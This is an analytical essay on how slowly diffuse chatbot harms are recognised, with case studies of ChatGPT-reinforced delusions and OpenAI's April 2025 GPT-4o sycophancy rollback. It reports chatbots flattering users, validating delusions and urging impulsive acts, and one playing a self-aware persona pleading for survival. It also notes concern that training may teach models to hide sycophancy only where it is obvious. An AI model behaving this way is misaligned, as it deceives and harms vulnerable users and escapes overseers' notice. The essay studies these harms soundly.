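# What slow detection of chatbot psychological harms implies for noticing diffuse influence by more capable AI

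## What detection lag is and why it matters for second chances

Detection lag is the time between the start of a harm and the moment people recognise it as a pattern. It is familiar in medicine, where a drug can injure patients for years before anyone connects the injuries to the drug. It also matters for AI now because chatbots hold enormous numbers of private conversations. Some of those conversations reinforced users' delusions for months or years before anyone saw a pattern, and a similar delay could hide a wider and fainter change in what people believe and do. Whether people would notice such a change in time to undo it bears on an old argument about whether humanity would get to correct a serious AI failure.

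ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in November 2026, according to Adam Fry, who runs consumer products at its maker, OpenAI, as reported in IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. Suppose a chatbot made a hundred million people slightly quicker to think the worst of a relative, and the share who fall out with a close relative in a given year rose from 2 per cent to 2.1 per cent. That would be 100,000 extra broken relationships. The question is who would notice the increase, and when.

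Users probably would not notice the increase in quarrels, because each of them sees only one set of conversations and one quarrel, and 2 million of the 2.1 million quarrels would have happened anyway. A family therapist whose fifty clients were all users would see one extra case in twenty years.

Journalists would do little better. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out that public databases of AI incidents draw on news stories, and so over-represent sudden, dramatic events and under-represent slow ones. As a test case, they estimated how many conversations with US users in 2024 included a chatbot encouraging, or failing to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Their estimate, based on usage figures, was about 2.4 million, but they found only two matching entries for that year in the AI Incident Database,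 a public collection of reports. The estimate is rough and may well be high, since it takes a failure rate that OpenAI measured on challenging conversations and applies it to all conversations about suicide or self-harm. Even if it were a hundred times too high, the database would still have missed nearly all of the cases.

Social media would catch some of the rest. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to pick out 575,000 posts about AI harms from 5.7 million Reddit posts written over eighteen months, and found kinds of harm that experts' lists overlook. But its filter drops any post that does not explicitly mention an AI tool. If a chatbot has made someone think less of their brother without their noticing, they would write about the brother and not mention the chatbot, so the filter would drop the post. The company that runs the chatbot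 has the conversations but doesn't know about the quarrels with the brother.

### Five dates and the intervals between them

*Diffuse harm* is harm spread thinly over many people, with no single event that reveals it. For example, a shop scale that reads one per cent heavy overcharges thousands of customers by a few pence each. A *concentrated failure* shows in an identifiable event. A burglary at the same shop could cause the same total loss, but the owner would find the broken door in the morning.

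Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, make much the same distinction between harms that accumulate and incidents that someone can point to. They attribute the difference in visibility to salience, attribution and measurement. All three apply to the scale. No single moment draws attention to the error, a customer who comes home with too few apples may blame their own arithmetic, and nobody can find the error without a second scale. Li and colleagues also warn that the categories overlap. A death, for example, is an identifiable event even when the harm behind it built up over months of conversation.

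Five dates are enough to time any harm. For the scale they might run as follows.

- Onset: on 1 March the scale slips out of true.
- First report: in May a customer complains, and the owner apologises and forgets about it.
- Recognition as a pattern: on 1 September the owner puts six complaints side by side and suspects the scale.
- Measurement of its size: in October an inspector with test weights finds that the error is one per cent.
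- Effective correction: by 1 November a technician has reset the scale and the shop has repaid its customers.

The order can vary, and measurement may come after correction or never happen. Someone may foresee a harm before it begins, as when an engineer warns in January that scales of this make tend to drift. Such a forecast is not yet recognition, because nothing has happened, but it can lead to earlier recognition if it prompts people to check. If nobody checks, a predicted harm can last as long as one nobody foresaw.

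The detection lag, L, is the time from onset to recognition, here six months. The response time, R, is the time from recognition to a correction that works, here two months. The time to irreversibility, T, runs from onset to the point after which nobody can undo the harm. If the shop shreds its receipts after a year and cannot repay anyone without them, T is twelve months. The *warning time*, T minus L, is the time left to act once somebody has recognised the harm. The shop had six months of warning time and needed two to respond.

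### When a second chance exists

A second chance, in the sense that matters for AI, is an opportunity to notice a serious failure and correct it before the loss is permanent. It exists only if

T > L + R

or, put another way, only if the warning time is longer than the response time.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a civilisational catastrophe, divides intervention into four steps: detect, understand, decide and intervene. The response time, R, covers everything after detection. According to the same analysis, stopping the source of a harm may leave its earlier effects in place, which is why resetting the scale did not count as a correction until the customers had their money back. The analysis also notes an exception for safeguards such as automatic limits on what a system may do, some of which work before anyone has understood or even detected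 the problem, so the length of the lag hardly matters for the harms they prevent.

Detection lag alone does not determine whether there is a second chance, as two invented cases show. In the first, a chatbot gradually leads its users to stop seeking second opinions on medical questions. Researchers recognise the pattern after three years, and retraining the model and rebuilding the habit takes another year. The change would become permanent only after ten years, when the clinics that gave second opinions have closed, so there is a second chance with six years to spare. In the second case, an AI agent with access to a power grid's controls starts to overload the transformers. An alarm sounds within one minute, but the transformers burn out after ten minutes and the operators need thirty to cut the agent off, so there is no second chance despite the fast detection.

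If the clinics in the medical case close after three and a half years, the answer is reversed, because recognition comes only six months before they close and the remedy takes twelve months.

T is usually the hardest of these quantities to pin down. Investigators can work out L afterwards from complaints, letters and logs. No similar record shows when a belief or habit becomes too hard to reverse, and people may find out only by trying and failing. T also depends on who bears the loss. The chance to reverse the harm ends for a user who dies, but it may last years longer for a society that can still retrain or withdraw the model.

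The inequality bears on the dispute over *first critical tries*, which are first attempts at something where failure would prevent any further attempt. In *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022) applied the phrase to AI systems capable of killing everyone. He argued that builders must get such a system's aims right the first time they run one at that level, because a mistake would leave nobody to try again. Yudkowsky grants that people can learn many things from weaker systems beforehand. The dispute is over whether such warnings would arrive in time and resemble the fatal failure closely enough to help. Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) argues that a gradual start need not leave time to react, citing France in 1940. French commanders expected a German army to need at least three days to cross the Ardennes forest, which would give them time to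 bring up troops. They were counting on T being longer than L + R, but it was not. One reader commented on the essay that the real disagreement is about how much carries over from weaker systems to stronger ones, a matter of degree that the essay's arguments do not settle. Slow recognition of diffuse harm makes the issue more pressing on either view, because people cannot learn from a failure until they recognise it.

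### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who worry about diffuse AI influence may mean that society notices its harms late, later than it notices other AI failures, or too late to correct them. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

Dating a harm's onset and its recognition is enough to show that people noticed it late, but not that they noticed it later than they would have noticed another kind of failure. Some break-ins also go undiscovered for a long time, so a fair comparison has to date those too. Showing that people noticed too late to correct the harm requires R and T, and even a short lag can be too long, as it was with the burnt-out transformers.

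Chatbots can improve substantially even when their harms are noticed late. Working from OpenAI's published figures, Mengesha and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT responded acceptably in about 40 per cent of conversations about suicide and self-harm until July 2025, and in about 92 per cent by the last three months of that year. But they also estimated that the number of bad conversations across all chatbots in the United States rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, because use grew faster than the failure rate fell. Whether the correction counts as effective depends on whether it is judged by the risk in each conversation or by the total harm.

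### How training on approval can produce a nudge

Nobody has to intend a nudge of the kind described above. The ordinary way of building a chatbot can produce one.

A company first trains a language model to predict the next word on a huge body of text, which produces a *base model*. It then shows people pairs of answers and asks which is better. From their choices it trains a second model, the *reward model*, to give higher scores to the kind of answer people pick. Finally, it adjusts the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. RLHF does a lot to make a model helpful and polite, but it also trains the model to give answers people approve of, and people sometimes approve of an answer because it agrees with them.

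*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or the user's good. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how approval training can increase it. In the idealised case, training reweights the base model's probability of giving answer y to prompt x according to the reward score r:

π(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y))

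Suppose every answer that endorses a user's false belief scores g points higher than every answer that corrects it. Training then multiplies the odds of endorsement by exp(βg), where β is how strongly training favors higher-scoring answers. If βg is 0.7, the odds double, and a model that used to endorse one false belief in five now endorses one in three.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models have such a tilt, using questions in which the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's own. For each question they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. Where the corrections scored higher, selecting harder for reward made the model more truthful. Approval training therefore favours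 correcting the user on most of these prompts, but favours agreeing with the mistake on a sizeable minority.

Later work complicates the idea that raters simply like flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large collections of human choices. People preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the margin was often widest where the user was right. The paper also found that placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. Some of the tendency predates approval training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of openly available models and found that every base model already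 leaned towards a claim placed in its prompt. Dropping a correct answer because the user objected was largely absent from the base models but appeared in every version that had gone through later training.

When a harm has several sources, turning off any one of them probably won't stop it, which tends to lengthen R. Sycophancy may do more to lengthen L. A user who enjoys being agreed with has little reason to complain, so the first report is likely to come from someone else, perhaps a spouse or doctor, who sees the person change but has never seen the conversations.

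## Chatbot-reinforced delusions from 2023 to 2026: how long each stage of notice took

A *delusion* is a false belief that a person holds on to whatever the evidence. Between 2023 and 2026 some chatbot users developed delusions, or sank deeper into ones they already had, while a chatbot agreed with them. ChatGPT told a recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet, and an accountant in New York that he was living in a computer simulation, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reported for the New York Times. Newspapers call this AI psychosis, though some of the people never reached *psychosis*, the psychiatric term for losing touch with reality. Most of the evidence concerns ChatGPT, and the dates are roughly these:

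- Forecast: 2020, inside OpenAI, about dependence on chatbot companions, and August 2023, in a psychiatric journal, about delusions.
- Onset: disputed, somewhere between December 2022 and early 2025.
- First reports to OpenAI's leaders: March 2025.
- Recognition as a pattern: May 2025.
- Correction: August and October 2025, in two steps.
- Measurement of its size: late October 2025 for OpenAI's own figures, with the true size still in dispute a year later.

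### What people foresaw

In 2020, before ChatGPT existed, outside developers could build on OpenAI's language model. One product that used it was Replika, an app for creating chatbot friends, and many users fell in love with theirs. When Replika began to charge for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety and suicidal feelings. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested the model with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found that it sometimes replied with disturbing, detailed guidance. Staff debated in memos and on Slack whether to let Replika use the technology. Some thought it was too risky, and others thought adults should be free to do what they wanted. The two companies eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for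 adult content. Krueger told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the later harm to users had been foreseen.

The predicted dependence already existed among Replika's users, and people at OpenAI had noticed it, but the remedy covered only one customer and one kind of content. OpenAI did not study its own users' emotional attachment until 2024, after outside testers of a more humanlike voice mode told the chatbot they would miss it. With a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), its researchers analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people through a month of daily use. The voice made no difference. The people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, although we can't tell from that finding alone whether heavy use made people lonely or lonely people used it heavily.

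The forecast about delusions came from Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University Hospital in Denmark. It began as a "gut feeling" after he tried ChatGPT, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. *ChatGPT psychosis?* (Dolan, 2025) recounts his August 2023 editorial, which argued that talking to something that seems alive, while knowing it is a machine, could push predisposed people into psychosis, especially if the machine confirmed their far-fetched ideas. He made up examples, such as a user convinced that a foreign intelligence agency was spying through the chatbot. No verified cases existed at the time, and his later editorial, *Chatbots and delusions*, described the original concern as speculation.

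The editorial's forecast was good, but it seems to have done little to speed up recognition. He had urged clinicians to get to know the technology so that they could spot chatbot-related symptoms. The editorial was still getting only about 100 views a month in May 2025. Views passed 1,300 in June, after newspapers had begun to report cases, so most readers found the warning when the problem was already in the news.

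### From one family's story to a pattern

Individual cases could come to light quickly. In an account reproduced in *Going Nova*, Tyler Alterman describes a relative, "Bob", who started chatting with ChatGPT and within a week believed it was a self-aware being called Nova who needed his help to survive. Bob asked friends to put their doubts to Nova, and the chatbot stayed in character. Alterman learned of this within the same week because Bob kept calling and texting about it.

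Families could notice a delusion within days, but it took months for anyone to collect their stories. Østergaard had been getting emails from users and relatives since his 2023 editorial. In March 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders of the company also received a run of puzzling emails. The senders reported, without complaint, that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was shedding light on the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked a few lieutenants to look into it, and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, later said that the messages had alerted the company to the behaviour.

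The pattern became public through a Reddit thread called "Chatgpt induced psychosis". A 27-year-old teacher had read her partner's chat logs and found ChatGPT addressing him as though he were the next messiah. Other people replied with similar stories about their relatives and partners. Rolling Stone covered the thread, and by early May technology sites had too, as in Slashdot's *After Reddit Thread on 'ChatGPT-Induced Psychosis', OpenAI Rolls Back GPT4o Update*. Like the shopkeeper's six complaints laid side by side, the thread let people see separate cases together. This was possible because one partner had seen the logs, which few partners do, and because strangers had a place to add their own cases.

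In June Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave an internal talk on making ChatGPT safe for vulnerable users, and afterwards colleagues told him about the difficult experiences of their own friends and relatives. By November Hill and Valentino-DeVries had found nearly 50 people who went through mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died.

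### Why the company did not see it

OpenAI had access to the conversations and had a team that investigated misuse. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, that team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and, as the law required, child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

The numbers that managers did watch were misleading. Since 2023 OpenAI had tracked how often people used ChatGPT, and by April 2025 the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure of success. Eugene Torres, the New York accountant, spent up to 16 hours a day talking to ChatGPT while he believed in the simulation, and this measure would have counted him the same way as a satisfied user.

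Automatic filters would not have helped much either. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) note that these filters are built to catch openly harmful messages, such as explicit talk of suicide, and are fairly insensitive to a belief that grows a little with each exchange. Tests before release often use short scripted conversations, while real ones can go on for days. To show how such a belief might grow, Dohnány and colleagues simulated 300 ten-turn conversations about a worrying event at work. One copy of a small OpenAI model played a user with some degree of paranoia, and another played a chatbot with one of six styles, from paranoia-reinforcing to inquisitive. Paranoia on each side raised paranoia on the other. Because no humans took part, the simulation is better evidence about how a chatbot adapts to a paranoid user than about how a real user would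 respond.

Watching only the companion apps would also have missed many people. Tech Policy Press' *We need to know more about how AI is affecting mental health* reports on interviews with nine people who had gone through what the researchers called delusional spirals. More than half had first come to chatbots mainly for practical work. Outside researchers seldom have direct access to chat logs. Some depend on logs that sufferers donate, and one analysis of nearly 400,000 messages drew on just 19 people.

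Still, this harm was comparatively easy to find. When a user announces that he is the messiah, the evidence is in the transcript, and OpenAI could have found it by searching. The user from the previous section who has gradually come to think less of a brother may never type anything that a search could find.

### Calculating the lag

If recognition came in May 2025, the detection lag, L, depends almost entirely on when the harm began, and three starting dates are defensible. The last column adds to L a response time, R, of five months, from May to OpenAI's October update.

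| Onset | Reason for choosing it | L | L + R |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | ChatGPT's first full month in use | 29 months | 34 months |
| May 2024 | Release of GPT-4o, later ChatGPT's default model | 12 months | 17 months |
| January 2025 | First trickle of a distinctive kind of case | 4 months | 9 months |

The best support for an early date comes from hospital records. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the notes of Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee from December 2022 to April 2026 and found 28 patients whose chatbot use had worsened a psychosis. Doctors documented four of those cases before GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and 24 after, so the harm existed in some form during ChatGPT's first year and a half.

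Those figures are also the main argument for May 2024, since most of the cases came after the release of GPT-4o, a model with a record of sycophancy. But they are weaker evidence than they look, because far more people were using chatbots by then. After newspapers covered the subject, doctors also had more reason to ask about chatbots and record the answers, which may explain some of the increase in recorded cases.

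*The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), an essay by Adele Lopez, is about chatbot personas that users believe they have awakened. Lopez found almost no cases of this pattern before January 2025, then a trickle, then a steep rise at the start of April. Lopez allows that some psychosis cases came earlier, so these dates apply to only one variety of the harm. If the late March 2025 version of GPT-4o was the only cause, the lag was five or six weeks.

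The long and short answers are compatible because a trickle of cases went unrecognised for more than two years, while newspapers reported a surge within months. People seem to have noticed the older cases only because of the surge. That is fairly reassuring about harms that surge. For an influence that stays at a low level, the 29-month figure is probably the better guide, and even that lag ended only because the number of cases jumped.

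The recognition date is also open to argument. Dating recognition from the March emails would take two months off each lag. Dating it from agreement among psychiatrists would add about seven months. Around December 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that leading psychiatrists increasingly agreed that chatbots might be linked to psychosis, according to Slashdot's summary, *AI Chatbots May Be Linked to Psychosis, Say Doctors*. On that definition R is negative, because OpenAI had already changed the model by then.

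For some people, these total detection times are too long however they are calculated. Adam Raine, a teenager in California, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and died in April, before the press coverage had started. His case did not involve delusion, but only about a month passed before the harm was irreversible.

### Whether the correction worked

R is three months if GPT-5, the default model from August 2025, counts as the correction, and five if the update of 3 October does. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reports that GPT-5 cut poor responses in mental health emergencies by more than 25 per cent compared with GPT-4o. The October update, dated in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), went much further. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a test on more than 1,000 mental health conversations,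 chosen because models tend to fail on them. An automated grader judged 92 per cent of the updated model's answers acceptable, against 27 per cent for the August version. Given how the conversations were chosen, the 27 per cent does not measure how the August model did in ordinary use, but it still makes that model hard to count as the correction.

Outsiders broadly agreed that things had improved. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the non-profit Common Sense Media, found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems but unable to pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation, where delusions tend to build. The MIT team found it much better in simulated crises but still weak when users described feeling addicted to chatbots. However, *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, JAMA Network's summary of a JAMA Psychiatry study, reports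 that all three versions of ChatGPT tested gave high rates of inappropriate or only partly appropriate answers to psychotic statements. GPT-5 did better than the free product, which most people use.

Some users then complained that the new model was cold and that they had lost a friend. In mid-October Altman announced that OpenAI had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and that ChatGPT could be friendlier again. Customers would soon be able to choose its personality, and adults would be able to have the erotic conversations that the company had ruled out after Replika. The same month Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to the message set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

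This evidence does not show that the correction was reversed. Bergson and colleagues cite 2026 simulations in which a later model, GPT-5.2 Instant, was more likely to challenge delusional ideas. But the sycophancy had come partly from giving users what they liked, and users still liked it in October 2025. The five-month response time measures how long OpenAI took to improve the model, not whether the improvement would last. In a later statement on safety in sensitive conversations, OpenAI called recognising risk that only becomes clear over time a difficult, long-term challenge. Its description of that work covered self-harm and harm to others but did not mention delusions.

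### Three estimates that measure different things

Recognition did not settle how many people were affected. There are three main estimates.

| Source | What it counts | Among whom | Period | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | ChatGPT's weekly users | One week | 0.07% |
| Bergson and colleagues | Psychosis that chatbot use had worsened, according to a doctor's notes | 215,712 mental health patients | 40 months | 0.013% |
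| Scott Alexander | People who seemed to someone close to them to have AI psychosis | Friends, relatives and colleagues of 4,156 blog readers | About a year | 0.01%, or 0.001% on a strict definition |

OpenAI published its figure on 27 October 2025. ChatGPT then had 800 million weekly users, so the figure equates to 560,000 people. A further 0.15 per cent, or 1.2 million, showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. OpenAI warned that these estimates might change materially as its methods improved.

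The figure of 0.07 per cent counts people who show signs of psychosis or *mania*, a state of abnormally high mood and energy, whatever the cause. Someone with long-standing schizophrenia who asks ChatGPT about hearing voices counts, even if the chatbot answers perfectly. False alarms can also greatly inflate a rate this low, and OpenAI says it has to tolerate some in order to catch enough real cases. A detector that caught every real case but also flagged one healthy user in 2,000 would give a rate of 0.07 per cent when the true rate was 0.02 per cent. The yearly total depends on how often the same people are counted again. It stays at 560,000 if the same people show signs every week, but reaches 29 million if they are new people each time.

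Clinicians at Vanderbilt noticed more patients arriving with delusions about AI and then checked the records, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). Bergson and colleagues searched patients' notes for AI-related words, excluded anyone without a diagnosed psychotic disorder, and read the remaining notes. This left 73 people. Seventeen had used AI in neutral ways, such as looking up recipes. Another 28 had delusions that featured AI but no documented chatbot use, and in the remaining 28 the chatbot had made the psychosis worse.

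Seventeen of those last 28 patients, or 61 per cent, were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 18 per cent of the neutral group. But the researchers classed the chatbot as the trigger in a previously healthy person in only three cases. They classed it as an amplifier of existing symptoms in 18 (64 per cent) and as the object of the delusion in six. Nearly all of the 28 had taken psychiatric medication before. Psychosis often builds up before anyone sees a doctor about it, so a chatbot can worsen a first episode without having caused it. Julia Sheffield, who co-wrote the study, suggests that people at this stage are especially vulnerable because their experiences are new and confusing and they are "hungry for answers".

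Bergson and colleagues' rate differs from OpenAI's by a factor of five, so they overstate the agreement when they say the two rates "converge". Theirs covers psychiatric patients over 40 months, while OpenAI's covers users in general in a single week. The Vanderbilt count also misses anyone who never saw a doctor and anyone whose doctor didn't ask about chatbots. Such counts can vary widely between studies. In Denmark, Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2025), in *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, found 38 patients whom chatbots may have harmed, in records that The Medical Republic's *Paranoid?* puts at around 54,000 patients, or 0.07 per cent. The match with OpenAI's figure is a coincidence, and some of the gap with Vanderbilt's arises because the Danish team counted other harms besides psychosis.

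Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, had tried to estimate the rate with a reader survey before any of these figures existed. *In Search Of AI Psychosis* describes the survey, which asked whether respondents, their relatives, their colleagues or their 100 closest friends had shown signs of AI psychosis. He assumed about 150 such people for each of the 4,156 respondents, or 623,400 in all. Respondents reported 77 cases, roughly one in 8,000, which he rounded to one in 10,000 a year. To check the method, he also asked how many of these people were called Michael or had an identical twin, and the answers came close to the known rates. But people are more likely to know a friend's name than whether the friend has delusions, and the check can't show whether chatbots caused the reported cases.

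Sixty of the cases were clear enough to classify as some form of AI psychosis. In 19 the person already had a psychotic illness, in 19 there were other risk factors, and in 16 the person had picked up odd ideas but was otherwise mostly normal. Only six people (10 per cent) had gone from no known risk factors to full psychosis, and the strict rate of one in 100,000 is based on them. Vanderbilt's share was similar, at three triggers in 28 (11 per cent). The numbers are tiny, but two quite different methods both suggest that chatbots rarely start a psychosis from nothing. The total number of people affected is much less certain. Applied to 800 million users, Alexander's strict rate would mean 8,000 people a year and his loose one 80,000.

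Doctors disagree in much the same way. John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at a Harvard teaching hospital, read the news stories and expected a wave of patients, but in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) he says emergency departments and clinics were seeing something very different. Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist at the University of California, had treated 12 patients in hospital with what he considers AI-induced psychosis by late 2025. Both could be describing their own clinics accurately. Vanderbilt's 28 cases over 40 months average fewer than one a month across the whole medical centre, so a psychiatrist there might easily have seen none.

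There is no figure for how many users were in trouble in the spring of 2025, when the reports were coming in, though one might have helped. OpenAI drew the sample behind its October figures after GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o, so those figures cover only ChatGPT after the first correction.

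## The April 2025 GPT-4o update: a fault noticed in two days and a milder one left in place

In spring 2025, OpenAI quickly caught one fault in ChatGPT. Its post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives most of the dates.

- Thursday 24 April: OpenAI began sending out a new version of GPT-4o.
- Friday 25 April: the rollout finished, and Altman announced on X that the model's intelligence and personality had both improved. Users complained about flattery straight away.
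- Sunday 27 April: after two days of watching early use, staff concluded that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed its *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before every conversation.
- Monday 28 April: they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.
- Tuesday 29 April: Altman said that free users had the old version back and that paying users should have it later that day, according to Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality*.

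The flattery was sometimes funny, as when ChatGPT told a user who had mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" that the idea had potential. It was more serious when another user wrote of feeling like both a god and a prophet, and the chatbot called this "incredibly powerful". OpenAI acknowledged that the update had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator published what he said were the system prompts from before and after the fix. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the first included an instruction to match the user's "vibe", and the second included one to be direct and avoid ungrounded flattery. But the fault was mainly in the model itself, so OpenAI later replaced it.

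### How users' approval outweighed an older signal

OpenAI trained GPT-4o on several reward scores at once, including scores for whether an answer was correct, whether it was safe and whether users liked it. The April update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

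An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose the older signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 3 points above the honest one. If the thumbs signal makes up 10 per cent of the total, the honest answer scores higher by 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 points. If it makes up 30 per cent, the flattering answer scores higher by 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 points, and more training makes the model more flattering. The two answers tie at 25 per cent, so a modest change in the weights can reverse the direction of training.

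OpenAI did not publish its real weights, and it described this diagnosis as an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, and OpenAI thinks the trouble may have come from the combination, which testing each change separately would not have revealed.

Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, quotes John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, who suspects that sycophancy arises when the person who writes the prompt also judges the answer. Thumbs data always has this weakness, because users rate the answers to their own prompts. Someone who asks for feedback on their own business plan wants the plan to be brilliant, whereas a stranger paid to rate that feedback doesn't particularly care.

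### What each check missed

OpenAI had several checks between training and release. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of test questions, covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, with mostly good results. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mainly with malicious users, rather than with people who make a harmless request, such as for an opinion on a poem, and get too much praise.

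No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not part of that process. ChatGPT was not supposed to flatter people under OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that its rival Anthropic had built a sycophancy test in 2022.

OpenAI then ran an *A/B test*, which gives two versions of a product to different groups of users and compares the results. Users preferred the answers of the new version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The test could hardly have caught the model's flattery, because it measured much the same thing that the new training signal had rewarded, namely how well the model pleased users.

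The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Nolan quotes, compared the result to New Coke, the 1985 recipe that won taste tests and then drew a public backlash. Piper suggested that flattery might win a single comparison, but that people tire of it when every answer contains it. If that is right, a longer test might have detected the annoyance, but it would have missed the users who never tired of the flattery.

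The last check was what OpenAI calls a vibe check, in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it feels. They thought something was off, but accounts differ on how clearly they explained it. According to the post-mortem, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some testers were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. On either account, the people in charge followed the favourable numbers over the experts' warning. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

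Lambert is fairly sympathetic to OpenAI. He estimates that the company had hundreds of signals to look at before release, and he says researchers skilled at improving measurable scores find it hard to overrule such signals on a feeling. The essay *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* is much harsher and argues that the testers should have had a veto. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behavioural problems block a release even when the A/B results look good.

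### The version OpenAI went back to

The version OpenAI restored, called GG, dated from 27 March. OpenAI's first statement about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described this version as more balanced. But Altman had just complained that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the chatbot "too sycophant-y and annoying", and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have meant losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

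Some users had noticed the problem with GG too. eWeek's *ChatGPT's Flattery Problem* describes complaints that the March update was too eager to please, including Reddit threads with thousands of upvotes. A news story reposted as Creative Collaboration's *Annoyed ChatGPT users complain about bot's relentlessly positive tone* (2025) is dated 21 April, three days before the HH rollout began. After that rollout, Goedecke wrote in *Sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"* that people had been making fun of OpenAI's models for flattery for months. OpenAI left GG in place despite the complaints about this milder fault.

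| | April version (HH) | March version (GG) |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 24 April | 27 March |
| Acknowledged by OpenAI or Altman | 27 April | By 28 April |
| Replacement | 29 April | 7 August |
| Detection lag, L | 3 days | About a month |
| Response time, R | 2 days | More than 3 months |

Altman remarked on the March version's milder fault during the uproar over the April update. Without that update, he might have said nothing about the fault for much longer, so the dates make OpenAI look quicker to notice it than it might otherwise have been. Even with his remark, OpenAI took longer to respond to the fault than to notice it.

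OpenAI did adjust the system prompt of the restored model, but its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that such changes have a more limited effect than further training. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list only one other change to GPT-4o before August, an instruction about generating images. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April. The restored model was its default for 100 days after the rollback, and during that time some users' delusions worsened.

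Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Goldman that a company trying to train out sycophancy might only teach a model to avoid it "when it'll be obvious". After the rollback, CNN (2025) asked ChatGPT whether the reporter was a god, and it replied that no evidence supported any human being a literal deity. The answer was sensible, but one question that invites flattery so openly can't rule out the problem Adler described.

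OpenAI published better figures when it released GPT-5 in August. On its sycophancy test, where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's standard model 0.052. In early trials on live traffic, sycophantic replies were less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o, by 69 per cent among free users and 75 per cent among paying users. OpenAI did not publish the underlying rates, so we can't tell whether GPT-4o flattered people in one reply in ten or one in a thousand. The company had also used a sycophancy score to train GPT-5, which may make GPT-5 look better on similar tests than it is. An outside audit, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), also found GPT-5 less sycophantic than GPT-4o, but still counted nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn in its test conversations.

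### Noticing a change and noticing a level

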